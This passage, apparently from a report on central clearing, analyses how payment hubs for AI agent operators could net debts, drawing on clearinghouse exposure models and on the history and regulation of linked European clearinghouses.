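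These averages hide large differences between dealers. With separate clearinghouses, Morgan Stanley's expected exposure falls to 0.58 of its former level, while State Street's rises to 1.01 because it had few swaps and no credit derivatives, and so almost nothing to clear. Clearing also reduces exposure less in bad conditions than the averages suggest. JP Morgan's average exposure falls to 0.65 with separate clearinghouses and 0.57 with one. The exposure it would exceed only one time in a hundred falls much less, to 0.92 and 0.90, so the choice between one clearinghouse and two makes little difference at that level.

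### Markets where a few firms have most of the connections

Duffie and Zhu assume that every participant deals with every other. In real financial markets, a few large dealers have many counterparties and most firms have only a handful. Garratt and Zimmerman (2015), in *Does Central Clearing Reduce Counterparty Risk in Realistic Financial Networks?*, extend the model to such markets. They replace the fixed number of counterparties, N − 1, with a number S that varies from one participant to the next. Writing E[ ] for an average over participants, a clearinghouse for one class lowers expected exposure only if

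√K + √(K − 1) < E[S]/E[√S]

If everyone has N − 1 counterparties, the right-hand side is √(N − 1), and the condition is the same as Duffie and Zhu's.

Garratt and Zimmerman first apply this to a scale-free network, in which a few firms have many links and most have few. Firms join one at a time, and each picks an existing link at random and connects to the two firms at its ends. Firms with many links are more likely to be at one end of the chosen link, so they gain still more. As the network grows, the average number of links approaches four and the right-hand side approaches 2.17. The left-hand side is 2.41 with two classes and higher with more. A clearinghouse for one of several classes therefore raises average exposure however large such a network becomes.

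If s is $1 million, a firm that deals with two counterparties in two classes has an expected exposure of $1.13 million without a hub. Moving one class to a hub raises this to $1.36 million, because offsetting only two balances at the hub saves less than the firm loses by no longer offsetting the two classes against each other with each counterparty.

Their other network has a core of firms that all deal with one another and a periphery of firms that deal only with some of the core. If one firm in ten is in the core and each core firm has a 10% chance of a link with each peripheral firm, a one-class clearinghouse can lower average exposure only in a market of more than 93 firms.

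A clearinghouse that raises average exposure may still be worth using if it also makes exposure less variable. Garratt and Zimmerman find that in a large scale-free network, a clearinghouse raises the average by a limited amount, while the variance falls by more and more as the network grows. Firms that fear rare, very large losses might accept that trade-off. In the core-and-periphery network, however, both the average and the variance rise when there are 29 firms or fewer.

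Agent payments may well have a similar shape, with a few shopping services and computing suppliers dealing with many smaller firms. But Garratt and Zimmerman also assume that two firms with a link deal in every class. A data supplier and a freight company might have only one kind of debt between them, so moving it to a hub would leave behind no other debts to net it against. Specialisation among agent operators would therefore make a one-class hub more useful than these results suggest.

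None of this affects the comparison between several hubs and a single joint hub. If a joint hub takes all the classes, K equals 1 and the hub breaks up no existing offsets, whatever the shape of the network.

### One-sided positions and common shocks

A hub can offset a participant's debts only if the participant both owes and is owed money. Kubitza, Pelizzon and Getmansky Sherman (2019), in *Pitfalls of Central Clearing in the Presence of Systematic Risk*, show how much this matters when one shock moves the whole market. In their model, each contract's return depends partly on a common factor, such as the state of the economy, and partly on factors specific to that contract. When the common factor moves, a dealer that has bought from some firms and sold to others gains on some contracts what it loses on the rest. A firm that has only bought gains or loses on all its contracts together, so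 adding counterparties doesn't offset its gains and losses in the same way.

Kubitza and colleagues use the American stock market as the common factor and estimate its correlation with returns on credit default swap indices at 0.43. They then consider a market with ten classes and a firm whose positions all face the same way. Without the common factor, the market needs at least 39 participants before clearing one class reduces the firm's exposure. Including the factor raises the minimum to 121. The market used for their main estimates has only 16 large dealers.

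The effect of netting one class through a clearinghouse differs more between firms when shocks are extreme. It then raises exposure for a firm with one-sided positions, however many counterparties the firm has, but lowers exposure for a dealer whose purchases and sales balance, even if the dealer has only two counterparties.

Kubitza and colleagues also include the sharing of losses among a clearinghouse's surviving members, which Duffie and Zhu leave out. When a single trader defaulted at Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden in September 2018, the surviving members had to share €107 million in losses. In Kubitza and colleagues' model, the cost of sharing such losses outweighs the benefit of netting for every type of participant in more than 80% of the possible states of the market. Some participants can still be worse off when one clearinghouse takes every contract. All these comparisons are with a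 market that has no clearinghouse, so they aren't evidence that several clearinghouses would do better than one.

*Loss sharing in central clearinghouses*, a later version of the same research by Kubitza, Pelizzon and Getmansky Sherman, measures how one-sided a firm is by its net-to-gross ratio. If an agent operator is owed $60,000 and owes $40,000, its gross position is $100,000, its net position is $20,000 and its ratio is 0.2. An operator that only buys has a ratio of 1. The lower a firm's ratio, the more it gains from clearing.

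Clearinghouses usually share losses in proportion to net risk, which also favours firms with balanced positions. Kubitza and colleagues show that a rule using both net and gross risk could spread the benefits evenly. Changing the rule wouldn't directly alter total netting, but it could affect which firms join, and a hub can't net the debts of firms that stay away.

### What the model leaves out

Expected exposure measures what participants stand to lose directly if their counterparties fail, but not whether one failure causes another. If C can't pay B, B may be unable to pay A, and A would then lose money because of a contract it wasn't party to. Duffie and Zhu acknowledge that their model leaves out such chains of default. A clearinghouse could stop a chain by absorbing the loss from C's default, or extend it by failing and leaving all its members unpaid at once.

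The model also gives a dollar of exposure to a hub the same weight as a dollar of exposure to another participant. A well-funded hub may be much less likely to fail than a participant, and if so, the model understates the benefit of clearing. But a hub's failure would do more damage, and clearing concentrates exposure in the hub. In the market with 20 operators, an operator's expected exposure to the data hub is $1.74 million, more than four times its remaining exposure to any one operator.

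Cont and Kokholm similarly object to merging clearinghouses solely to improve netting. A joint clearinghouse for very different contracts would need more sophisticated risk management, and an operational fault would affect every class of contract. Choosing between one clearinghouse and several would require modeling these risks as well as exposure.

Finally, the model holds positions fixed. A dealer that can net more cheaply at a new clearinghouse might trade more there or change its counterparties, so the final exposure could be higher or lower than the value the formulas give.

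### Which agent debts a hub could offset

The argument applies to agents only where their dealings create debts that can cancel. Two debts can cancel only if both are unpaid, of the same kind and for definite amounts, and if the participants have agreed that one may reduce the other. A seller that disputes a refund doesn't yet owe a definite sum that a hub could subtract from what the seller is owed.

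| What agents owe or do | Can a hub offset it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid charges for data, computing or tool use | Yes | The charges are sums of money due later |
| Refunds and credits payable in money | Yes, once the amount is settled | They reduce or reverse other sums of money |
| Prepaid credit at one supplier | Only against charges from that supplier | No other participant has to honour it |
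| Hours of a standard computing service | In principle, against hours of the same service | Participants must accept the hours as interchangeable |
| Purchases that an agent pays for immediately | No | No debt remains |
| Messages and instructions | No | A reply doesn't cancel the message before it |
| Completed actions, such as a booking or a deleted file | No | Only a resulting fee or compensation can be netted |

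A hub that mainly relays messages would therefore lose no netting if its traffic moved to several rivals. Neither would a hub that checks completed work but leaves each payment to settle separately, as the RAILS design does.

Even among payments, much of the traffic may have little to offset it. A household's shopping agent buys goods but rarely sells any, so its operator's net-to-gross ratio is close to 1 if the operator is responsible for the payments. Combining its bills at a hub could reduce the number of transfers but not the amount it owes. Better candidates for netting are firms whose agents both buy and sell, such as a company that buys data from some operators and sells analysis to others.

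Immediate payment also removes exposure more completely than a hub can, because a seller that is paid before it returns the data has no unpaid claim to lose. A hub that collects a day's charges and settles the difference would create exposure during that day, in exchange for fewer transfers and less cash tied up. Netting is therefore more useful for work that a buyer must inspect before paying, for services billed monthly, and for businesses that can't keep money ready for every purchase.

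Where debts do remain open, agent operators may have less existing netting to lose than banks. Duffie and Zhu assume that every pair of dealers nets all its classes together, but two operators whose agents have only just met may have no agreement to do so. If the 20 invented operators kept data and computing debts separate, each would start with an expected exposure of $15.16 million instead of $10.72 million. A data hub would still lower that to $9.32 million, a much larger reduction than if they had started at $10.72 million. With five operators, the hub would also lower each one's exposure, from $3.19 million to $2.39 million. Splitting the debts between two hubs would still lose some of the netting that one hub could provide, unless a link allowed balances at one to offset balances at the other.

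## How links between hubs recover netting

A link lets a participant keep all its dealings at one hub, so its debts and claims can cancel as fully as if one hub served everyone. But the link also exposes the hubs to each other, so it lowers total exposure only if the extra netting removes more exposure than the link adds.

### Three contracts for one deal

Suppose operator X belongs to hub 1, operator Y belongs to hub 2, and X's agents buy $3 million of data from Y's agents on credit. Novation across the link replaces this debt with three contracts: X owes hub 1 $3 million, hub 1 owes hub 2 $3 million, and hub 2 owes Y $3 million.

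Garvin describes the guarantees behind these contracts in *Central Counterparty Interoperability*. Each clearinghouse guarantees to the other that its side of the trade will go through, and guarantees to its own participant that the other clearinghouse will perform. If X fails, hub 1 must still pay hub 2, and Y still receives its money. If hub 1 fails, hub 2 must still pay Y, even though hub 1 no longer pays hub 2.

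Now suppose Z, another participant of hub 1, owes X $2 million for computing. X's debt and its claim are both at hub 1, so X owes that hub only $1 million. Without the link, X would have had to join hub 2 to deal with Y through a hub, and could not have offset its debt there against its claim at hub 1.

The hubs also net what they owe each other. If hub 1 owes hub 2 $3 million, and a participant of hub 2 owes a participant of hub 1 $2.5 million, hub 1's debt to hub 2 falls to $0.5 million. Inter-hub exposure therefore depends on the net value of all dealings across the link. It can still be large, because the link carries the dealings of every pair of operators in different hubs.

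### What a link saves and what it adds

In *Central Counterparty Links and Clearing System Exposures*, Cox, Garvin and Kelly measured these two effects by extending Duffie and Zhu's model. They start with N firms that all belong to the same two unlinked clearinghouses, each clearing one class of contract. When the clearinghouses link, each firm moves both classes to one of them and leaves the other, so N1 firms end up at the first and N2 at the second. The amounts that firms owe each other stay the same, so only the netting changes.

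Cox and colleagues add up what the clearinghouses would lose if a participant or another clearinghouse failed, because this determines how much collateral they need, whereas Duffie and Zhu add up what participants would lose. In the model, every balance is equally likely to favour either side, so the two totals are equal on average and the earlier figures for 20 operators still apply.

Before the link, a firm's balance at each clearinghouse has a standard deviation of s√(N − 1). With two clearinghouses and N firms, total expected exposure is

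2N × s√(N − 1)/√(2π)

After the link, each firm's two balances merge into one. If they vary independently and by the same amount, the merged balance has √2 times the standard deviation of either one, so the clearinghouses' exposure to all the firms is

N × s√(2(N − 1))/√(2π)

The link adds a balance between the clearinghouses. It combines N1 × N2 pairs of firms and two classes, so its standard deviation is s√(2·N1·N2). Each clearinghouse would lose money if the other failed while owing it, so this exposure counts once for each of them:

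2 × s√(2·N1·N2)/√(2π)

Adding the last two expressions and dividing by the first gives the ratio of linked to unlinked exposure:

R = (1/√2) × (1 + 2√(N1·N2)/(N√(N − 1)))

The link lowers total exposure if R is less than 1. The factor 1/√2, about 0.71, is the ratio for a single clearinghouse, and the second term in the brackets is the exposure that the link adds. This added exposure matters less in a large market. Doubling the number of firms at each clearinghouse doubles the inter-hub exposure but multiplies the exposure to participants by about 2.8, because there are twice as many balances and each is about 1.4 times as large.

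Cox and colleagues apply the formula to SIX x-clear and LCH.Clearnet, two linked European clearinghouses that had 71 and 159 participants in 2011. R is 0.75, so the link removes 25% of the exposure, whereas a single clearinghouse would remove 29%. The calculation starts from a hypothetical case in which all 230 firms belong to both clearinghouses, and then assumes that each firm leaves one.

Under the same assumptions, a link lowers exposure whenever the two hubs have at least seven participants between them. Few clearinghouses are anywhere near that small. Of 35 that reported their membership to an international committee for 2011, the smallest two had five and nine participants.

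The next table adds the linked case to the earlier results for the 20 invented operators.

| Arrangement | Exposure per operator ($ million) |
|---|---|
| No hub | 10.72 |
| Two separate hubs, ten operators at each | 7.33 |
| Two separate hubs, everyone joins both | 3.48 |
| Two linked hubs, ten operators at each | 3.02 |
| One hub | 2.46 |

The $3.02 million consists of $2.46 million between the operators and their hubs, the same as with one hub, and $0.56 million between the two hubs. If all the operators had belonged to both hubs, the link would reduce each operator's exposure by $1.02 million through netting, but the new exposure between the hubs would offset more than half of that. If they had been in two separate groups that dealt with each other directly, the link would cut exposure from $7.33 million to $3.02 million. Cox and colleagues leave such groups out of their comparison because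 a link would also give firms access to new partners, and they would probably trade more.

### What weakens the gain

The formula assumes that debts in the two classes are independent and vary by the same amount. If the standard deviations are s1 and s2 and the correlation is ρ, the factor 1/√2 becomes

√(s1² + s2² + 2ρ·s1·s2)/(s1 + s2)

When an operator's data and computing balances are positively correlated, they seldom cancel, so moving them to one hub saves little. With 20 operators split evenly between the hubs, a link raises total exposure once the correlation passes about 0.32. In the European example, with 71 and 159 participants, the threshold is about 0.78. If the two balances always moved together, the link would save nothing and only add inter-hub exposure.

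The correlation depends on positions as well as prices. Even when two clearinghouses clear the same share at the same price, a firm may be buying through one and selling through the other. Cox and colleagues therefore set the correlation to zero even for clearinghouses that handle the same products.

Unequal risk has a similar effect. If an operator's computing balance is typically $10 million and its data balance $1 million, combining the two can remove only a small part of the computing balance. In the market with 20 operators, the link stops helping once computing debts vary about 3.6 times as much as data debts.

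A link recovers less netting when some operators stay at both hubs, even if debts are uncorrelated and equally risky. These operators still have their data debts at one hub and their computing debts at the other, so they gain no netting. They also add traffic to the link, because they still clear computing at the computing hub. An operator that has moved everything to the data hub must therefore send its computing deals with them across the link.

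If ten of the 20 operators keep both memberships and the rest divide evenly, R rises from 0.87 to 0.99, which leaves almost no gain. With 12 double members, R is 1.01. Larger markets are less sensitive to double membership. With 230 participants, R would be about 0.89 if half of them kept both memberships. Firms may have good reasons to keep both, and in Europe some did because clients preferred a particular clearinghouse.

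Cox and colleagues also simulated a market in which one price movement affects every participant's debts in a class. R then stays well above the formula's value, even with many participants, although it still falls below 1. A link may therefore help less in a market-wide shock than the formula implies.

### More than two hubs

The same reasoning works for M linked hubs of equal size, if M separate hubs would each have cleared one of M equally risky, uncorrelated classes. Merging a participant's M balances reduces exposure by a factor of √M. But every hub now has exposure to M − 1 others. The ratio becomes

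R = (1/√M) × (1 + (M − 1)/√(N − 1))

Cox and colleagues reach the same formula for more than two clearinghouses. They don't work out the case of 20 operators, but its values follow directly from the formula. The exposure columns below are for operators' debts split into M equal, independent parts, with one part at each hub when the hubs are separate.

| Number of hubs | Separate hubs, everyone joins all ($ million per operator) | Linked hubs, each operator joins one ($ million per operator) | R |
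|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.48 | 3.02 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 7.78 | 7.54 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 11.00 | 13.18 | 1.20 |

Four linked hubs have a lower ratio than two, but their exposure is higher, at $4.15 million compared with $3.02 million. The ratio falls only because four separate hubs would have lost so much more netting. From about a dozen hubs onwards, linking them is worse than leaving them separate.

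Enough links between enough hubs recreate the web of direct debts that hubs were supposed to replace. With 20 hubs, every operator is its own hub, and the 190 links are the 190 pairs of operators. The exposure between hubs is $10.72 million per operator, the same as with no hub. The other $2.46 million is each operator's balance with its own hub, which is meaningless when they are the same firm.

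Cox and colleagues' own example is less extreme, because it has only four clearinghouses and many more participants. It covers LCH.Clearnet, EuroCCP, EMCF and SIX x-clear, which were linked with one another in European share trading and had 105 participants in total. R is 0.65, compared with 0.50 for a single clearinghouse. They warn that the example greatly favours links, since in practice many of the participants would belong to all four clearinghouses.

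Cox and colleagues also consider a "meta-CCP", a clearinghouse for clearinghouses that would net each member's dealings with all the others into a single balance. They give R as 0.54, but their formula yields 0.58. More importantly, the formula includes only what the meta-clearinghouse could lose if one of the four clearinghouses failed, not what those four could lose if the meta-clearinghouse failed. They count both sides' exposure for direct links, and doing the same for the meta-clearinghouse raises R to 0.67, slightly worse than the 0.65 for direct links. Counted that way, a hub for hubs lowers exposure relative to direct links only when it joins more than five hubs of equal size.

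### When a small hub links to a large one

In *To Link or Not To Link?*, Anderson, Dion and Perez Saiz (2013) reach a less favourable conclusion about links. They study a small domestic clearinghouse and a large foreign one that clear the same type of contract. Before the link, domestic firms clear trades with each other at home and trades with foreign firms abroad, so they belong to both clearinghouses. Foreign firms belong only to the foreign one, where they already net all their trades. The link lets domestic firms leave the foreign clearinghouse but gives foreign firms no extra netting.

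Anderson and colleagues include in total exposure both what firms would lose if a clearinghouse failed and what clearinghouses would lose. They find that with 20 foreign firms, a link raises this total unless there are roughly a third as many domestic firms.

Suppose there are five domestic and 20 foreign firms and s is again $1 million. The link removes $6.3 million of exposure between firms and clearinghouses, all from the netting of five firms. It adds $8.0 million between the clearinghouses, so total exposure rises from $104.0 million to $105.7 million. With 20 domestic firms, the link removes $41.3 million and adds $16.0 million.

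The domestic clearinghouse takes on most of the added exposure. When five firms leave the foreign clearinghouse, the domestic one's exposure rises from $4.0 million to $13.8 million, because it now guarantees its participants' foreign trades and also depends on the foreign clearinghouse. The foreign clearinghouse's exposure falls from $48.0 million to $43.1 million, but it loses the five firms' fees. Anderson and colleagues doubt that two such clearinghouses would link unless regulators pressed them to or the domestic one could charge more.

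A regulator may also care more about clearinghouses' exposure than firms'. Anderson and colleagues weight clearinghouses' exposure by ω, which is 1 in the figures above. By their formula, a link with a clearinghouse of 20 foreign firms lowers total exposure only if there are at least seven domestic firms when ω is 1, or nine when ω is 2. If only clearinghouses' exposure counted, as in Cox and colleagues' measure, it would take 15. Anderson and colleagues' measure is therefore more favourable to links than Cox and colleagues', so it can't explain why Anderson and colleagues are more sceptical of them.

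The difference comes from which firms belonged to which clearinghouse before the link. Cox and colleagues assume that foreign firms had also joined the domestic clearinghouse, so those firms gain from combining their balances too. They find that a link works better when one side is much larger, because fewer deals then cross the link. The next table shows Anderson and colleagues' measure, with equal weights, for the same 25 firms and debts from three starting points.

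| Membership before the link | Total exposure before ($ million) | Total exposure after ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm belongs to one hub, and the two groups deal directly | 157.3 | 105.7 |
| The five also belong to the large hub, as Anderson and colleagues assume | 104.0 | 105.7 |
| Everyone belongs to both, with debts split evenly between the hubs | 138.2 | 105.7 |

The result after the link is the same in every row, so whether the link helped depends only on the starting point. Cox and colleagues argue that their assumption suits many smaller clearinghouses, and note that most participants at Australia's futures clearinghouse are large international banks.

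When a new agent hub wants to link to a dominant one, the middle row is the most likely case. The new hub's first operators would probably need the dominant hub anyway, while the dominant hub's other users would have little reason to join the new one. The last row is closer to a market where large operators already pay for several memberships, as some payment companies do today. The first row would fit better if the two hubs had developed in different industries or countries, and linking them would bring the largest gain.

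### Collateral for the link

The gain in netting reduces the collateral that participants must post, but the hubs need further collateral for the link itself. If collateral equals expected exposure in the market with 20 operators, one hub would collect $49 million. Two linked hubs would collect the same amount from their operators and need another $11 million, half for each hub's claim on the other. Two separate hubs that everyone joined would collect $70 million. Real clearinghouses set margin to cover at least 99% of likely price changes, so they collect much more than the average loss. If debts are normally distributed, though, both the margin and the average loss grow in proportion to the standard deviation, so the comparison between arrangements still holds.

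Operators of linked hubs could overlook the $11 million because each one's margin would look sufficient. Cox and colleagues summarise a model of this problem from Mägerle and Nellen's *Interoperability between central counterparties* (2011). Linked clearinghouses can collect as much initial margin from participants as a single clearinghouse would, but still leave the whole system short of collateral if they don't properly cover their exposure to each other. The shortfall is more likely when more than two are linked or when they set margin to different standards. If hub 1 sets margin to cover a 10% fall in prices and hub 2 covers only 5%, an 8% fall could ruin hub 2 and leave hub 1 with an unpaid claim.

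Garvin argues that collateral for a link between hubs must be additional to the margin participants post for their own positions. Suppose instead that Y posts $1 million in margin to hub 2, which passes it to hub 1 as security for the link. If Y then fails, hub 2 needs the money to cover Y's losses, but hub 1 is holding it. If hub 2 fails as well, the same $1 million must cover two losses. This combination is likely, since a clearinghouse would most probably fail because its participants had failed.

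Clearinghouses can also require too much collateral. Mägerle and Nellen found that the methods European clearinghouses were then using could allow a failure to spread from one to another, especially in groups of more than two. They also found that new guidelines from regulators would remove this danger, but only by requiring more collateral than necessary.

The form of the link affects who posts collateral. Garvin distinguishes a peer-to-peer link, in which each clearinghouse posts collateral to the other, from a participant link, in which one clearinghouse joins the other much as an ordinary participant would. Only the joining clearinghouse posts collateral in a participant link, so it must find other resources to protect itself if the other fails. A small agent hub that needed access to a large one might have to accept such terms.

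The amounts are large compared with what any one participant posts. According to *The challenges of derivatives central counterparty interoperability arrangements*, linked clearinghouses quickly become each other's largest participants, and there is no obvious source for the extra margin these concentrated positions require. In the model, with 71 participants at one clearinghouse and 159 at the other, each clearinghouse's expected exposure to the other is about seven times its exposure to a typical participant.

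### Offsetting across hubs without a full link

Some arrangements recover part of the netting without letting participants of different hubs deal with one another. Under cross-margining, two clearinghouses coordinate their risk management and require less collateral from participants whose positions at one clearinghouse offset their positions at the other. Under mutual offset, a participant can transfer a position from one clearinghouse to the other, where it may cancel an opposite position.

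Another possibility is compression, which the European Systemic Risk Board describes as changing or replacing existing contracts so that gross positions shrink while every participant's net position stays the same. Suppose operators A and B both belong to two unlinked hubs. A owes hub 1 $3 million, hub 1 owes B $3 million, B owes hub 2 $3 million, and hub 2 owes A $3 million. The four debts form a loop, so all the parties can agree to cancel them at once. Until they do, hub 1 could lose $3 million if A failed, even though A has a claim of the same size on hub 2. Cancelling the debts removes that risk without creating a claim between the hubs.

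*Deepening the Secondary Market* (2026), a paper about a netting system called Cycles, presents such loops as a complement to links between clearinghouses. It cites D'Errico and Roukny, who found that compression can overcome the netting failures that fragmented clearing causes.

Compression has limits that a link between hubs doesn't. It can cancel only existing debts, so exposure builds up again between rounds. Someone also has to compare balances at both hubs to find the loops. An operator that belongs to only one hub can't take part, because each loop has to reach an operator through one hub and leave it through another.

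## The risks that links created between European clearinghouses

Europe has had linked clearinghouses since the early 2000s, mainly for government bonds and shares. In 2009 regulators stopped the first large group of share links because a failure at one clearinghouse could spread to the others, and they allowed the links only with extra collateral. European authorities reviewed the links in 2016 and 2019 and reported no losses. But no linked clearinghouse had failed either, so the extra collateral has never been tested in a failure.

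### Why users wanted links

The French clearinghouse LCH.Clearnet SA and the Italian clearinghouse CC&G designed a link for Italian government bonds in 2002 and opened it in August 2004, according to *Possible systemic risk and cost implications of interoperability arrangements* (2016), a report by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator.

Most links for clearing shares came later. Many exchanges and clearinghouses signed a voluntary code of conduct, dated November 2006, that gave each a right of access to the others unless there were specific concerns about risk. New trading venues were then starting to compete with the national stock exchanges and used different clearinghouses. EMCF, a Dutch clearinghouse, served Chi-X and BATS, while EuroCCP served Turquoise.

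Suppose a bank bought a company's shares on Chi-X and sold the same number on Turquoise. Changes in the share price no longer affected it, but it had to post margin on the purchase at one clearinghouse and on the sale at the other. AFME, which represents banks and other firms in European financial markets, supported links because they would combine trades from several venues into a single delivery and let users pay into fewer default funds.

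The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) found that demand for links came from trading venues and clearinghouses' users, not from the clearinghouses themselves. This isn't surprising, since a link makes it easier for participants to leave a clearinghouse.

### How regulators held up the share links

In the second quarter of 2009, LCH.Clearnet's London clearinghouse, SIX x-clear of Switzerland, EuroCCP and EMCF signed several agreements to link with one another. Shortly before the link between LCH.Clearnet and EMCF was due to open on 2 November, LCH.Clearnet told its shareholders that regulators were worried about the margin between clearinghouses and that it could not extend its links until the regulators had finished a review (Finextra, *LCH.Clearnet suspends interoperability work as watchdogs probe risks*). De Meijer's *Are we facing European CCP interoperability regulation?* (2010) calls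 the decision unexpected.

LCH.Clearnet already had a working link with SIX x-clear for trades on the London Stock Exchange. Funds Europe reported that LCH.Clearnet's links had caused no problems since 2003, but that there was little experience of linking several clearinghouses. The Dutch central bank had rejected EMCF's first application. An EMCF spokesperson told the securities trading magazine The TRADE that the bank was most concerned about the quality of the collateral and potentially unlimited exposure between clearinghouses.

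In a joint statement on 12 February 2010, the British, Dutch and Swiss authorities required clearinghouses to hold collateral for their links in addition to what they collected for participants' own positions, according to The TRADE. Clearinghouses had to hold this collateral before any problem arose, and if one of them failed, the others' money must not be trapped inside it. The authorities let the clearinghouses decide how to raise the collateral.

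EuroCCP had already proposed that each clearinghouse enlarge its own default fund to cover the possible failure of the others, according to The TRADE's *EuroCCP warns against margin sharing for CCP links*. Each clearinghouse would hold this money itself, so none of it could be trapped in a partner that fails. But participants who never use the link would also have to pay into the larger fund. ESMA later found that some clearinghouses used this method, while others relied on extra margin or separate pools of collateral.

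The four clearinghouses submitted new applications in August 2010. According to The TRADE (2010), regulators then wrote that they found the plans sound in principle but weren't yet satisfied with the timing of collateral transfers or how clearinghouses would hold the collateral. EuroCCP's chief executive, Diana Chan, said the regulators also wanted to measure how much business passed through each link. ESMA reported that nearly all the share links in its 2016 survey were running by the time the EU's clearing law took effect.

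### Five links in 2019

Five links existed by January 2019, and the ESRB described them in detail. The percentages below are the average share of a clearing service's business, by value, that passed through the link from late 2015 to mid-2018.

| Link | What it covered | Share of business through the link |
|---|---|---|
| CC&G and LCH SA | Italian government bonds, including repos | 80.3% of CC&G's fixed-income clearing; 16.8% of LCH SA's |
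| EuroCCP and LCH Ltd | Shares and exchange-traded funds | Growing in importance for EuroCCP |
| EuroCCP and SIX x-clear | Shares and exchange-traded funds | 25.6% of SIX x-clear's |
| LCH Ltd and SIX x-clear | Shares and exchange-traded funds | 32.3% of SIX x-clear's |
| LCH Ltd and SIX x-clear's Norwegian branch | Shares, bonds, repos, securities loans and exchange-traded share derivatives | 1.5% of LCH Ltd's share clearing |

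(LCH.Clearnet had by then shortened its name to LCH, and a repo is a sale of securities with an agreement to buy them back later.)

One clearinghouse can depend on a link much more than the other. LCH SA's participants used the Italian link heavily to reach the Italian bond market. Trades across the link made up 80.3% of CC&G's service but only 16.8% of LCH SA's, so LCH SA's service must have been nearly five times as large. This estimate is rough, because clearinghouses may not all have reported their figures in the same way. A failure at LCH SA would have threatened most of CC&G's bond business, while a failure at CC&G would have affected about a sixth of LCH SA's.

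By 2016 both clearinghouses belonged to the London Stock Exchange Group, so the link that carried the most margin joined sister companies rather than rivals. SIX x-clear is a better example of dependence on competitors, since its two main links together carried 57.9% of its share clearing.

### What EU law requires

The European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), adopted in 2012, requires regulators to approve a link before it opens. Each clearinghouse must already have EU authorisation or, if it is based outside the EU, EU recognition. Its supervisors then examine the link together with other authorities, including the central banks whose currencies it uses. Links that already existed went through this process when EU clearinghouses applied for authorisation under EMIR.

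Linked clearinghouses must collect margin from each other, and each may use the margin it holds only if the clearinghouse that posted it fails. Cœuré stressed in *The international regulatory agenda on CCP links* (2015), a speech he gave as a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, that a clearinghouse can't use this margin to cover an ordinary participant's default. If the clearinghouse holding the margin fails, it must return it.

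Clearinghouses are not allowed to pay into each other's default funds. If they did, one could lose money whenever a participant of the other failed, even if both clearinghouses survived. But without these contributions, each has less protection if the other fails, so they charge each other more margin than they would charge a comparable participant.

Participants pay for that extra margin. LCH Ltd, for example, multiplied each participant's ordinary margin by a set factor. The ESRB found that clearinghouses charged everyone who used a linked service, including firms whose own trades never went through the link. According to ESMA, it is hard in practice to tell how much of a participant's position came through a link.

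The margin posted for a link is also less safe than ordinary margin. Suppose a participant posts €10 million for its own positions and €2 million for the link, which its clearinghouse passes to a linked one. If the participant's clearinghouse fails, the participant should get the €10 million back, but the linked clearinghouse can keep the €2 million to cover its losses, even though the participant did nothing wrong.

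Regulators disagreed about whether a clearinghouse could pass on the €10 million too, the double use of collateral that Garvin argued against. The Bank of England read EMIR as forbidding this. Other authorities pointed out that the law refers to controls on the reuse of participants' collateral, which would make no sense if reuse were illegal. ESMA concluded that clearinghouses could reuse it if they covered the added risk, but that a national regulator could refuse permission.

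### If a linked clearinghouse fails

A clearinghouse's failure can spread directly across a link because the linked clearinghouse must still pay its own participants. EU clearinghouses must be able to survive the failure of their two largest participants in extreme but plausible market conditions, so one would probably fail only after at least three large participants had failed, or after an exceptional loss of another kind. The linked clearinghouse would probably be under strain at the same time, since the two may share large participants. In one of the links that ESMA surveyed, the clearinghouses had 45 and 38 participants, with 17 belonging to both, and in another they shared 11. In at least one link, the shared participants tended to be the larger international institutions.

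ESMA argued that direct losses were still very unlikely. In its simplest example, a clearinghouse's resources cover losses in 99.9% of cases, and the margin it has posted to its partner covers 99%. The partner loses money only if a 0.1% event uses up the clearinghouse's resources and a 1% event then uses up the margin. Multiplying the two probabilities gives one in 100,000. But the second event may be much more likely once the first has happened, because large price movements tend to happen together and the same participants may be failing at both clearinghouses. ESMA describes the events as dependent, so one in 100,000 is best read as a lower limit.

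If the margin did run out, losses could reach the surviving clearinghouse's participants. Suppose a linked clearinghouse had failed in 2019 and cost EuroCCP €50 million, and EuroCCP held €40 million of its collateral. Under its rules at the time, EuroCCP would have used the collateral first, then €3 million of its own money. The remaining €7 million would have come from its default fund, to which all of its participants contributed. A partner's failure could therefore still draw on a clearinghouse's own default fund, despite the ban on paying into the partner's fund.

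The ESRB considered it unlikely that participants of a failed clearinghouse could move to a surviving linked one, although Cœuré thought links might help in this way and ESMA listed it as a benefit. A clearinghouse has up to 24 hours to transfer positions, but admitting a new participant involves an application, bank accounts, a visit and approval by a risk committee. The participant would also need fresh collateral while its old collateral might still be held at the failed clearinghouse, and the surviving one might not clear the same products. Only firms that already belonged to both could move quickly, and a main purpose of the link was to make a second membership unnecessary.

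### Exposure that neither side can cap

A clearinghouse can tell a participant to post more margin or reduce its position, but a linked clearinghouse can't reduce its position in the same way, because that position is the sum of what its participants have traded across the link.

Suppose participants of clearinghouse 1 buy €100 million of bonds from participants of clearinghouse 2, then sell the same bonds to others at clearinghouse 1. The first buyers have no position left, so they need to post little or no margin. But clearinghouse 1 still depends on clearinghouse 2 to deliver the bonds. If participants keep trading in the same direction, this dependence grows, even though neither clearinghouse has chosen to increase it and none of the participants who resold the bonds looks risky.

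ESMA found that linked clearinghouses could have large exposures to each other. In one of two links it examined in 2015, the margin that the clearinghouses required from each other was well above the largest participant's, though the total from participants was 1.5 to 2 times as large. In the other link, the margin between the clearinghouses was similar to what they required from participants.

The main safeguard is to raise the margin as the exposure grows. The ESRB also discussed position limits for derivatives links. A clearinghouse near its limit could refuse trades across the link unless they reduced the exposure, while still accepting trades between its own participants. This would cap possible losses but cut participants off from part of the market when the link was busiest. Without a limit, clearinghouses must be able to find margin for whatever exposure their participants create.

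### When the margin falls short

A clearinghouse may have to post more margin to its partner than it collects from the participants whose trades created the exposure. In an example from ESMA, a participant holds two positions that almost cancel, only one of which crosses the link. Its own clearinghouse counts both and collects a margin of 20, but the partner counts only the one that crosses the link and requires 100. The first clearinghouse must find the other 80 elsewhere.

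The gap can be wider with three clearinghouses. If one of the participant's positions goes to a second clearinghouse and the other goes to a third, each of those two may ask the first for 100. The first clearinghouse then has to post 200, though it collected only 20. Different formulas can also cause a gap. One clearinghouse may set margin at the loss it expects to be exceeded on only one day in a hundred, while another uses the average loss on those worst days, which is higher.

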